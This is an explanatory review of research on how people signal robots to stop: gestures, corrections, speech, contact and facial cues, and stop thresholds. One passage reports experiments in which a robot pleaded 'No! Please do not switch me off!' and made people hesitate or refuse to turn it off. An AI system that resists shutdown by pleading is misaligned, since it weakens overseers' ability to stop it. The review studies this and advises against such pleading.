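Elicitation studies are a common way to choose gestures for computer interfaces. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) cites reviews that found more than 267 of them, with an average of 25 participants and 16 intended effects each. Obaid, Häring and colleagues used the method with 35 people and Nao, a small humanoid, in *User-Defined Body Gestures for Navigational Control of a Humanoid Robot* (2012). Participants watched a video of Nao performing one of eleven actions, such as turning left or stopping. They then made a gesture to command that action, and a researcher made the robot perform it. For "stop", a typical choice was an open hand facing the robot.

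To measure how far people agree, researchers sort the gestures for one effect into groups of identical ones and calculate an agreement score:

A = sum of (group size / number of participants)²

Suppose 20 people each propose a gesture to stop the block-sorting arm. Twelve show a palm, five cross their forearms and three draw a hand across the throat. The score is then:

A = (12/20)² + (5/20)² + (3/20)² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445

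This is the chance that two random draws from the 20 proposals show the same gesture, if the same person's proposal can be drawn twice. A would be 1 if all 20 people chose the same gesture and 0.05 if they all chose different ones, even though nobody would agree. *Gesture Agreement Assessment Using Description Vectors* (2019) criticises the score for this overestimate. Lyu and colleagues avoid it by using a newer agreement rate that compares only different people. With n participants, this rate equals (n × A − 1) / (n − 1), which gives 0.416 in the example and 0 when nobody agrees.

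By the usual thresholds, an agreement score above 0.3 is high, but for a stop control, the share of people whose gesture the robot would miss is more informative. A robot that recognised only the palm would miss the gestures of 8 of the 20 people, and one that also recognised crossed forearms would still miss those of 3. Strazdas and colleagues, who asked their participants for gestures after the tasks, found fairly consistent gestures for stopping and much more varied ones for starting. They suggest that the two most popular gestures for each action could cover most users.

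The score also depends on how finely researchers sort the gestures. In one of Lyu and colleagues' situations, the robot malfunctioned and rushed towards the participant, who had to signal an emergency stop. Each person did this twice, giving 48 responses, and the agreement rate for the cues they reported using was only 0.07. The rate was this low partly because the researchers counted every combination of cues separately. At least two in five responses included a raised palm, but these were split between a palm alone (21%), a palm with a spoken command (15%) and a palm with a spoken statement (6%). Combining these three groups would raise the rate to about 0.17.

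Agreement scores don't measure how people react under time pressure. Obaid and colleagues' participants knew they had to produce a gesture, yet they took an average of 2.25 seconds to begin one after the video ended. In that time, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, the slower speed in Kirschner and colleagues' startle study, would travel 56 cm. Lyu and colleagues' participants had already seen every situation in a demonstration, and the robot was virtual and could not hit them. Even so, they moved their upper bodies in 17 of the 48 emergency responses, compared with about a tenth of responses overall, and the second most common observed response was to look at the robot and lean away. With a real robot, people might well lean away more often and raise a palm less often, but these studies did not test that.

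Studies that ask people for gestures can also miss that they would prefer another channel, such as speech. Although Obaid and colleagues' participants knew that Nao did not respond to speech, many talked to it anyway, and 63% said they would prefer to combine speech with gestures. Several who had experience with robots or gesture tracking said they would rather stop the robot by voice.

Unlike a palm gesture, a gesture to the left or right can be ambiguous. When someone facing a robot points to their own right, they may mean that side of the room or the robot's right, which is on the other side. Obaid and colleagues saw both uses. The ambiguity matters little when a person points at a particular hole in the board, but a great deal when they gesture for the gripper to move to one side.

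### What people are trying to achieve

The same mistake can lead to different responses because people want different things from the robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people six videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot was learning to clean a room without hitting the furniture, and the other to push a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants described how they would help the robot learn, which produced 204 answers. From these, the researchers built the TOSS framework, which divides a teaching decision into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

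A trigger is the robot behaviour that prompts a person to respond. People judge whether the behaviour is a habit or a one-off, whether to compare it with the robot's own progress or with what the task demands, and whether they want it. An objective is what the person hopes to change, which may be how the robot moves, what it achieves or what it knows. A signal is how the person tries to change it. Hilpert and colleagues list evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstration, sharing information and deliberately withholding a response.

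If the block-sorting arm keeps dropping red blocks in the yellow hole, one person might think it doesn't know the rule and tell it that colours must match. Another might think it knows the rule but moves carelessly, and ask it to slow down. A robot that recorded both remarks simply as criticism would miss that the first was about its knowledge of the rule and the second about how it moves.

The strategy is the person's broader plan. Some participants wanted to coach the robot, and others wanted to add a sensor or make the task easier. In the remaining two strategies, the person leaves the robot alone, either to let it explore or because it seems to have mastered the task. Hilpert and colleagues add that a person who leaves the robot to explore may have run out of ideas.

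The framework is more useful as a list of possible meanings than as a guide to how often each occurs. Participants could not intervene, faced no danger and answered a question about helping the robot learn, so they had little reason to mention stopping the robot. One researcher did the primary coding, though colleagues reviewed the categories and 26 people checked the result in a workshop.

### Designing for these reactions

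To notice objections, a robot needs to accept speech as well as gestures, such as a raised palm or a hand reaching for the block. Strazdas and colleagues propose that a robot could be safer if it required several kinds of input together. This is sensible for a command that starts a movement, because a stray word would then have no effect. But if stopping also required several kinds of input, the robot would ignore a person who shouts with both hands full. One clear cue should be enough to stop the robot, even though this would cause more false alarms.

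The robot also has to recognise corrections that don't sound like corrections. Software that only checks for "no", "stop" or "wrong" would miss "could you please put it in the other basket?" The robot has to compare the request with what it has just done. If it has already put the item in one basket and the person asks for a different one, the request is a correction, however polite. The same applies when someone repeats an instruction that the robot has registered as complete, particularly if they speak louder or add detail.

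Silence is harder to interpret because it can mean that the person approves, hasn't noticed the mistake, has frozen, wants the robot to work things out alone or has given up. People's reactions weakened during the laundry study, which may be a problem for learning methods that treat being left alone as approval, such as those of Spencer and colleagues and of Korkmaz and Bıyık. If people object less to the sixth error than to the first, a robot that keeps making the same mistake may treat their resignation as approval.

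## When do people step in, and when do they hold back?

In the laundry study, some people said "no" before an error happened, while others watched it happen and showed no reaction. When people step in depends partly on their expectations of the robot, their experience, how close the robot comes and how they feel about stopping it.

### A robot that usually fails and one that usually succeeds

To tell whether a correction was necessary, researchers have to know what the robot would have done without it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, a study at Yale University, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) knew this because they had planned every movement in advance. Their robot arm placed coloured shapes into holes of the matching colour, much like the block-sorting arm, and 60 people each supervised 64 attempts. People missed a correction when they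 let a planned failure happen, and made an unnecessary one when they corrected an attempt that would have succeeded.

The researchers programmed the arm to succeed in 25% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest for a spot on the workbench near the right hole. The arm also moved in one of three styles, which made six groups of ten people. Participants corrected the arm by taking hold of it and guiding it. When they let go, it continued to the nearest hole.

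The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the arm followed its plan, and everyone received the maximum payment.

Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They had also expected people to distrust the poor robot and interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. They report the reverse in each case:

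| | Poor robot (25% success) | Good robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of planned failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of planned successes | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Average time before the first correction, direct movements | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Share of the path still to travel at that point, direct movements | 4.6% | 14.2% |

Their explanation is that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the "benefit of the doubt" and wait until it is clearly about to fail. People let the poor robot finish about 95% of its path before taking hold of it, which fits this explanation.

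Fatigue is another possible explanation. People supervising the poorly performing robot had to correct about three in four attempts, and they might have given up on some of them, as some participants in the laundry study may have done. However, participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which suggests that they were still learning what to expect from the robot.

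Unnecessary corrections averaged 9.8% but varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Since nobody can score below zero, a few people who often corrected unnecessarily probably account for much of the average. The timing results are also less certain than their p-values would normally indicate, because the tests treated about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

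Wang and colleagues suggest that a good robot might occasionally make a deliberate, harmless mistake, so that people correct it less often when it is doing well. They did not test this. Deliberate mistakes would also give the person more to watch for, and the robot would have to know in advance which mistakes are harmless.

### How much does silence tell the robot?

If a robot takes silence as approval, it will learn the wrong thing when an attempt that nobody corrected was a failure. Wang and colleagues report that the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, called the false omission rate, was 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. They therefore advise developers to be more cautious about silence when the robot is good.

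These figures don't reconcile with the other rates in the same study. The poor robot had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If a person missed 11.3% of the failures, 5.4 failures went uncorrected. If the person interrupted 2.0% of the successes, 15.7 successes went uncorrected. The false omission rate should then be:

5.4 / (5.4 + 15.7) ≈ 26%

For the good robot, with 16 planned failures and 48 planned successes, the same calculation gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 43.3), or about 1%.

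Calculating a rate for each participant and then averaging those rates would change the answer above slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. With an average of 11.3% missed corrections, the average false omission rate for the poor robot can't fall below about 8.5%, however the misses are spread across participants. The reported rates don't fit the number of corrections well either. They imply about 1,287 corrections of the poor robot and 608 of the good one, but an appendix counts 1,411 and 539.

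The numbers fit much better if somebody swapped the labels "poor" and "good" on both the missed corrections and the false omissions. The poor robot's missed correction rate would then be 2.8% and the good robot's 11.3%:

| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Calculated from the published rates | 25.7% | 1.0% |
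| Calculated with the missed-correction labels swapped | 7.9% | 4.0% |

The last row nearly matches the published figures in reverse order. The swap also implies 1,409 corrections of the poor robot, almost exactly the number in the appendix, but its estimate of 568 for the good robot is still too high. When Wang and colleagues leave out the first 32 attempts, their figures again fit the swap closely.

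The labelling mistake is only inferred from the published numbers, and checking it would require the raw data. If there was a mistake, people missed more of the good robot's failures than the poor robot's, as the researchers originally predicted. The "benefit of the doubt" would then explain why people corrected the poor robot later, but not how many failures they missed. The missed-correction result is therefore too uncertain to guide a design. The findings that people corrected the good robot earlier, and more often unnecessarily, don't depend on these labels.

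Both calculations also contradict the advice to be more cautious about silence with a good robot. Silence is less reliable with the poor robot in both, where it is wrong 26% of the time in one and 8% in the other. The poor robot fails three times as often, so even if people miss only a small share of its failures, those misses are numerous compared with its few successes. This matters most for robots that learn from being left alone. If someone says nothing while the block-sorting arm is still in early training, the software should give that silence less weight than it would after months of good results.

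### Showing where the robot is heading

People might step in at better moments if they could see earlier what the robot was about to do. Legible motion is shaped so that an observer can tell the robot's goal early. Researchers distinguish it from predictable motion, the short, efficient path people expect when they already know the goal.

Suppose the red and yellow holes are side by side at the far end of the board. The direct paths to them look almost the same until the last few centimetres. A legible path to the yellow hole would curve out to the yellow side from the start. This route is less efficient, but a person who sees a red block curving that way has more time to object.

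The robot arm in the Yale study moved in three styles: legible, predictable and illegible. In the illegible style, it first moved towards holes it was not going to use. Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to make people more accurate and lead them to correct the arm sooner, but they found no significant evidence of either.

Legible motion may still be useful. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Half of the planned failures also ended near the right hole, where exaggerating the movement does little to show that the robot is aiming beside the hole rather than at it. People who wait until a robot that performs poorly has nearly finished before stepping in also gain little from knowing its goal early.

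Wang and colleagues even advise against legible motion for a poor robot, but the evidence for this is weak. They compared how hard people pushed with how close the gripper ended up to the correct position and angle. With the poor robot, the correlation was 0.18 for predictable motion and 0.01 for legible motion, where 1 is a perfect match. They suggest from this that predictable motion may encourage more careful corrections. Their p-value for the difference is 0.0075, but this is the smallest from 11 comparisons, and the usual adjustment for that many tests raises it to about 0.08. Even with a correlation of 0.18, effort predicts very little about precision.

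A robot can also show its intentions with its eyes. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) built a robot with two arms and a screen for a face. Its eyes turn towards whatever the robot is attending to, and in the "mirror" version, each pupil also displays an image of it. If the robot is about to put a can on the wrong plate, the person can see that plate in its eyes before the arm moves there.

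Each of the 33 participants used the robot with and without the mirror images. They asked it to put an object on a plate and said "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot could pick up the wrong object (a first-step error) or take the right object to the wrong plate (a second-step error). The researchers did not mention the eyes, so any benefit could not be due to instruction.

| Average time until "stop" | Ordinary eyes | Mirror eyes |
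|---|---|---|
| First-step errors | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Second-step errors | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |

People stopped the robot significantly earlier with the mirror images when both kinds of error were analysed together (p < 0.05). Krüger and colleagues do not report a separate test for first-step errors. A rough check from the published averages and standard deviations gives a t value of about 1.5 for first-step errors, below the usual threshold of about 2, and about 2.1 for second-step errors. This check treats the two sets of times as coming from different people, so a test that compared each person's own times might be more sensitive. The published result supports an overall benefit but doesn't establish the 0.86-second gain for first-step errors. If that gain is real, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel about 21 cm less before the person objected.

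The potential gain was much larger. The robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there, and a few participants stopped it about 10 seconds earlier than people did without the mirror images. Krüger and colleagues observed that most of the others seemed to notice the look but waited to see whether the arm would move there too. A glance is ambiguous because the robot may be about to use an object or only scanning the table. The researchers had also asked participants not to interrupt correct actions, which gave them a reason to wait until they were sure.

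People may therefore need to know both where the robot is heading and that they are welcome to object early. Krüger and colleagues expect people to stop the robot earlier with more practice. But a visitor who has just walked up to the robot will probably still rely mainly on the movement of its arm.

### What experience changes

Experienced supervisors may be slower to step in than beginners. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recording of each tunnel and could help once by placing a waypoint, a position on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point to see how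 much more of the tunnel the robot covered.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They responded to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping beside a wall. More experienced people waited to see whether the robot would free itself. One participant with some background gave it 10 to 20 seconds because it "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time".

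The novices stepped in early, but their help made no significant difference to how much ground the robot covered. After help from the other two groups, it covered significantly more than it did alone. In the first tunnel, novices and people with some background sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. In the third tunnel, the robot did better on its own than with human help. It made no serious mistake until near the end, so most of the help it received was unnecessary.

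Novices also rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the people in between, though only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable ratings. A robot that gives more weight to corrections from people who seem confident could therefore favour the least helpful ones.

The study had only five experienced participants, and its statistical tests appear to treat each person's four attempts as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Allowing only one intervention also gave people a reason to save it, and the experienced participants may have understood this better. With unlimited interventions, they might have stepped in sooner.

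Waiting is also safer in a simulated tunnel than at a workbench. A stuck robot loses time while the supervisor decides, but an arm moving towards someone's hand can cause an injury. If a novice stops the arm too early, it loses one attempt, which is usually acceptable for a stop control. The software can still treat the novice's advice about where to go next with caution.

### How close people let a robot come

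People also stop a robot that hasn't made a mistake because the robot has come too close. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) measured this with 41 seated people and a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall. The robot walked straight towards the person from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second. The researchers asked participants to click a mouse button when it reached the closest distance they found comfortable.

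The robot held its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to stretched out 45 cm in front of its body. The researchers used two rooms of the same length, one 2.5 metres wide and the other 5 metres wide. With the arms down, the robot came to rest at an average of 62 cm in the narrow room and 66 cm in the wide one. With the arms stretched out, the average was about 98 cm in both rooms.

When the robot reached towards people, the stopping distance, measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, increased by 31 to 36 cm. Stretching out the arms brought the hands 45 cm closer, so they still ended up 9 to 14 cm nearer to the person than the front of the robot's body did with the arms down. The increase could come entirely from the robot taking up more space in front, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this from a reaction to the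 posture itself.

An average is a poor guide for a robot that has to approach many different people, so Gao and colleagues calculated the distance that covers 80% of the final stopping positions. This was 0.88 metres with the arms down and 1.47 metres with them stretched out. A robot that stopped itself at that distance would stay outside the stopping positions of about four in five people.

The researchers then used these distances to plan an approach to 1.10 metres. A robot with its arms stretched out would have to stop at 1.47 metres. If it then lowered its arms, it could continue to 1.10 metres, where the model predicts that about 8% of people would stop it. This was only a calculation, and people might react differently to a robot that lowers its arms right in front of them.

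The distances are also specific to this experiment. They reflect the time people took to click and the distance the robot needed to stop. Participants were mostly young people from a university community, and they held a button they had been told to use. Without it, some might have leaned away, as people did when Lyu and colleagues' virtual robot rushed at them.

People don't always stop a robot that makes them uncomfortable. Of the 41 participants, 36 said they felt more constrained by the robot's closeness in the narrow room, and their comfort ratings there were slightly but significantly lower. Yet stopping distance did not differ significantly between the two rooms. A robot that monitored only the stop button would have missed this discomfort.

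### Reluctance to switch off a robot

A robot's social behaviour can also make people hold back. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) asked people to switch off a robot they had just worked with. According to IEEE Spectrum's *good news humans have trouble killing robots*, each person cooperated with a Philips iCat robot on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and the researchers varied how intelligent and agreeable the robot seemed. People hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds before switching off the intelligent, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds for the unintelligent, disagreeable one. Switching the robot off also meant wiping its memory, which makes the decision much weightier than pausing a machine.

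An objection from the robot has a similar effect. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, let 85 people choose whether to switch off a robot after either a sociable or a machine-like interaction. For about half, the robot objected. Slashdot's *new study finds its harder to turn off a robot* reports that it begged "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that 13 of the 43 people who heard this refused to switch it off. The other 30 took about twice as long to do so as people who heard no objection.

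Horstmann and colleagues were surprised to find that people hesitated longest when a robot objected after behaving like a machine rather than sociably. Designers therefore can't assume that a plain, functional robot can object without making people hesitate.

An industrial arm can provoke social feelings without speaking. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an arm nodded and leaned in as if it were interested. A researcher then asked them to switch it off. For half the students, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the other half it slowly folded itself up before the power went off. Of the 20 students who saw the collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, often as a death, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold.

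Oberlender and Erel recorded how the students felt afterwards, and their results don't show whether the students hesitated or would hesitate next time. The arm had also greeted the students and seemed to follow their work, so an arm that only sorted blocks might provoke weaker feelings.

None of these experiments involved a robot that was about to hurt someone or break something, so participants could take their time. Sympathy probably wouldn't make someone wait 34 seconds if their hand were in the path of a robot arm. Reluctance is more likely to matter when the danger is mild or uncertain, such as when a friendly household robot carries a full cup a little too fast.

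Designers can give people less reason to hesitate by making a stop feel minor. Someone who knows that the robot will keep its memory and can soon resume has less reason to feel guilty than someone who has to switch it off completely. The robot also shouldn't plead or object when someone reaches for the control. These suggestions follow from what made people hesitate in the experiments, but none of these researchers tested a stop control like this.

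### Watching for hours

Participants in these studies had short sessions and plenty to respond to, but some real supervisors work longer with less to respond to. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators of delivery and search-and-rescue robots who watch camera feeds for long periods or wait for an alert before looking. A poorly designed interface can overload them or draw their attention to the wrong place.

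The better a robot works, the less practice its supervisor gets at stepping in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a work on software agents, describes how people who rarely need to intervene lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means, yet are expected to step in when they need it most. Much of its evidence concerns programmers who review code written by AI, but the problem is much older. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces it through decades of research on automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). Later work in that tradition describes complacency as people paying less attention to whatever a machine is already handling.

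People who quickly correct a robot that fails a quarter of the time may still miss the single failure of a nearly perfect one. The Yale study couldn't test this properly, because even its good robot failed in 16 of 64 attempts. At the 95% success rate that the fleet in *Learning while Deploying* reached, 64 attempts would include only about three failures. At 99%, most sessions of that length would include one or none.

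Having the robot ask for help can reduce the need for constant attention. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants preferred this to deciding when to step in, and the preference was strongest among novices. But a robot can ask only if its software detects that something is wrong. In the third tunnel, the robot never got stuck, but it turned into a long passage it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it.

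## How can a robot recognise that someone wants it to stop?

When a robot's software misses a mistake, the robot can stop in time only if it recognises that a person has objected. The person first has to react. A microphone, camera or force sensor then records the reaction, software estimates what it means, and a rule determines whether the motors stop. Each step takes time, and the request can be lost at any of them.

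The accuracy of gesture-recognition software doesn't account for people who never make the gesture. In Lyu and colleagues' study of a virtual waiter, about 42% of responses to an emergency included a raised palm. A camera system that recognised 90% of raised palms would catch only about 38% of responses (0.42 × 0.90).

### Spoken stops and interruptions

Speech software has to distinguish a stop request from everything else people say. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, by Cao, Moon and colleagues, describes a system that does this for a talking robot named Luna. If someone talks over Luna and the software detects "stop" or the robot's name, Luna stops talking immediately. For other interruptions, a language model classifies what the person is doing as agreeing, helping, asking for clarification or trying to take over, and the software responds accordingly.

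Twenty-one people did a timed task with Luna, choosing desert survival equipment, and also discussed capital punishment with it. To provoke interruptions, the researchers sometimes had Luna talk for about a minute without a break. They count 104 of 111 interruptions (94%) as handled successfully. They estimate that a robot that stopped talking at every interruption would have handled 85% successfully, because it would also have stopped whenever someone said "okay".

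Speech recognition missed "stop" or the robot's name in 4 of the 47 interruptions that contained one, which matters for a stop control. The researchers also excluded five interruptions from a 35-second period when the speech-to-text service lagged, probably because of a network fault. That is reasonable when judging the language model, but counting the five as failures lowers the success rate to 90%. The same fault on a robot arm would leave a person unable to stop it by shouting, so a robot should recognise its stop words with software that runs on board.

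Cao and colleagues stopped speech rather than movement, and they don't report how long Luna took to react. Two of Luna's rules suit conversation, where finishing a sentence is harmless, but would be dangerous on a robot arm. Luna ignores most interruptions when it has less than two seconds of speech left, but an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 50 cm in two seconds. If someone tries to take over within five seconds of Luna starting to speak, Luna may summarise its point before yielding.

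People may also avoid the stop word. Some of Luna's users felt uncomfortable saying "stop" or the robot's name because it would be rude to a person, which fits the polite corrections in the laundry study. On seven occasions, people seemed about to interrupt, for example by opening their mouths, but made no sound, so an arm that listens only for "stop" would miss these cues.

Anyone within earshot can use a spoken stop command, including people who mean harm. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines this risk.

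### Hands in view

Software can check a camera image for a particular gesture, such as a raised palm, or for any hand in a dangerous place. Stiber and colleagues' coffee robot used the second method, which is simpler. It located people's hands in the webcam image, checked whether any overlapped its workspace, and if one did, paused until the hand withdrew. The robot didn't have to guess what the person meant, but this method works only if anyone who enters the workspace has a hand in view.

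Stop gestures are hard to recognise because people also move their hands while talking. Participants gestured during 30% of the coffee robot's errors, but they also gestured outside errors in 38% of interactions. To count as a stop request, a gesture needs a distinctive shape and direction, such as an open palm held towards the robot. By contrast, people physically helped the robot during 44% of errors and never did so outside them. A hand reaching towards the robot's work is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, as well as a safety hazard.

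### A deliberate push or an accidental bump

A robot arm can also detect a person's reaction through physical contact. According to *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025), contact software may need to determine whether anything touched the robot, where, whether the contact was intentional, and whether it came from a person or an object. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) states that most collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, stop as soon as they detect a collision, without analysing it further.

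Software that does analyse the contact tracks how the force changes over time. *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly* describes methods that distinguish collisions from intended contact by how quickly the torque, or turning force, on the joints changes. Human Robot Collaboration LAB's *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (2025) uses a set of decision trees to classify contact from the joints' positions, speeds, effort and estimated external torque in windows of about 200 milliseconds.

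The robot then responds to the type of contact. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021), a neural network reads the joint torques. The arm moves away after an accidental contact and yields to a deliberate one, so that a person can guide it. The review *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) describes a similar division, but there the robot interrupts its motion after an accidental contact.

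Neither category covers a deliberate touch meant to stop the robot. Someone who grabs the forearm in alarm touches it on purpose, but wants to stop the arm, not guide it. A sudden grab probably raises the torque as abruptly as a collision, so the software might label it an accident and stop, which would be the right response. Someone calmly holding the arm still is harder to interpret. The software may treat this as guidance and carry on when the person lets go, as the arm in the Yale study did.

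A robot is safer if it pauses at any unexpected contact and classifies the contact afterwards. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 5 cm in the 200 milliseconds before the software begins to classify the contact. If the person was guiding the arm, a short pause does little harm.

A robot can detect touch quickly. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested a robot with a touch-sensitive covering and reports that it reacted within 0.29 seconds at most, equivalent to about 7 cm of travel at the same speed. When the robot took more than 0.2 seconds to react, the estimated force averaged 60 newtons, below the 280-newton limit that the researchers applied. These figures include only collisions that the robot reacted to, so they don't show how many it missed.

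Contact software also has to allow for forces that the task itself produces. The block-sorting arm meets resistance whenever a block catches the edge of a hole. If it paused every time, the person beside it would soon ignore the pauses.

### Faces and posture

Cameras can look for expressions and posture too, but many of the reactions that people show during errors are just as common at other times. The coffee study recorded both:

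| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

As with laughter, the two columns can't be compared directly, but they show that a smile is nearly useless as an alarm, while shock, grimacing and freezing are more promising. Freezing is especially interesting because an enabling switch doesn't detect it, but 14% of 43 errors is only six cases.

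People also reacted slowly, showing the first visible reaction an average of 18.8 seconds after they could have noticed the error. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably account for much of this average. Even so, some errors would be over long before a camera could detect a reaction.

Researchers have tried to automate this through a series of competitions, beginning with *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), which used recordings of people with a robotic well-being coach. The latest, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), supplied webcam videos of 45 people watching clips of robots and humans. Forty clips showed failures and six did not. Software had to tell from the viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure.

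The organisers' own model, tested on nine people who were not in its training data, had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%. This measure averages the accuracy on failures and on non-failures, so guessing would give 50%. The model labelled nearly every clip a failure. Its first correct detection came on average 8.8% of the way through a failure clip, but a model that nearly always reports a failure will usually be early.

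In a second task, 29 people watched clips that ended before the outcome and predicted whether it would be good or bad. The model had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of video of the person's face. Given one person who expected a bad outcome and one who expected a good one, it would correctly tell which was which about 56% of the time, again close to chance. Three teams submitted models, and each beat the organisers' model in at least one task.

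These tests may understate how much software can detect from faces, because every failure clip in the first task is labelled a failure, even if the viewer shows no reaction. No software could identify those clips from the face alone. But a robot that relies on faces would also miss a failure when the person watching doesn't react.

Familiarity with the person may help. *Head and Shoulders* trained software on people's movements in about 238,000 video frames and found that it detected errors well when it had seen the person before. This approach could work for someone who shares a bench with the robot every day, but not for a visitor.

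When the evidence is uncertain, the robot can also ask the person. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot that asks, "Is everything going according to plan?" when someone's reaction suggests it has made an error, such as picking up a green pipe instead of the blue one they asked for. If the person says no, the robot apologises and corrects the mistake. The delay hardly matters when the robot has picked up the wrong pipe, but asking could be far too slow when its arm is heading towards someone's hand.

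Researchers have also used faces for teaching. Cui and colleagues' 2020 EMPATHIC framework learned to estimate rewards from people's facial reactions. Such estimates can improve with repetition, but a stop control may get only one observation.

### Brain signals after an error

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people see a mistake, the recording often shows a characteristic change, called an error-related potential, before they say or do anything. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used this response to correct a robot as it chose between two objects. DelPreto and colleagues later combined EEG with muscle sensors so that the person could indicate the right choice with a hand gesture.

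This approach works best when the robot makes a choice at a known moment, because the software examines a short stretch of EEG after that moment. When an arm drifts gradually off course, there is no such moment. The signal shows only that the person has noticed something wrong, and they may not want the robot to stop. Above all, the person has to wear electrodes, so the approach can't help someone who has just walked up to the workbench.

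### When is a signal strong enough?

Since no cue is certain, the software has to estimate the probability that the person wants a stop. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, provide a useful way to think about this. In their study, people steered a simulated robot by sipping and puffing through a straw. A person might intend a hard puff but produce a soft one, so the software treats the intended action and the measured one separately. Applied to a stop, the same reasoning gives:

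P(stop wanted | signal) ∝ P(signal | stop wanted) × P(stop wanted)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The estimate depends on how often people produce the signal when they want the robot to stop, and on how often they want it to stop at all. Turning the estimate into a probability also requires knowing how often the signal appears when nobody wants the robot to stop.

Gopinath and colleagues use their estimate to block or replace commands that people probably didn't intend, but only when confidence in the estimate is fairly high. A dedicated stop control should be exempt from this. If a person with a tremor presses it, the robot should stop even if the software classifies the press as accidental.

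For other signals, the robot needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the person wants a stop, C_false the cost of stopping unnecessarily, and C_miss the cost of continuing when the person wanted a stop. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of continuing is p × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging this gives the rule:

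stop if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the arm is moving near someone's hand, and a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a false one. The robot should then stop if the probability that someone wants it to is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. This means it should stop even if there is a 98% chance that nobody wants it to.

How sure the robot must be that someone wants it to stop depends on what it is doing. If the arm is about to put a red block in the yellow hole with nobody nearby, a missed stop might be only four times as bad as a false one, because someone can move the block afterwards. The robot should then stop if the probability that the person wants it to is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A doubtful murmur that falls below this threshold could still justify a stop when missing it would do more harm.

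### The burden of false alarms

A 1% threshold is different from a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold is how likely a stop request must be before the robot stops. The false-alarm rate is how often the software stops the robot when nobody wants it to, and even a low rate adds up over a working day.

Suppose the software decides every five seconds whether to stop the robot, and 1% of those decisions are false stops. Over eight hours, it would make 5,760 decisions and wrongly stop the robot about 58 times, or about once every eight minutes. Reducing this to one false stop per eight-hour day would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.017%.

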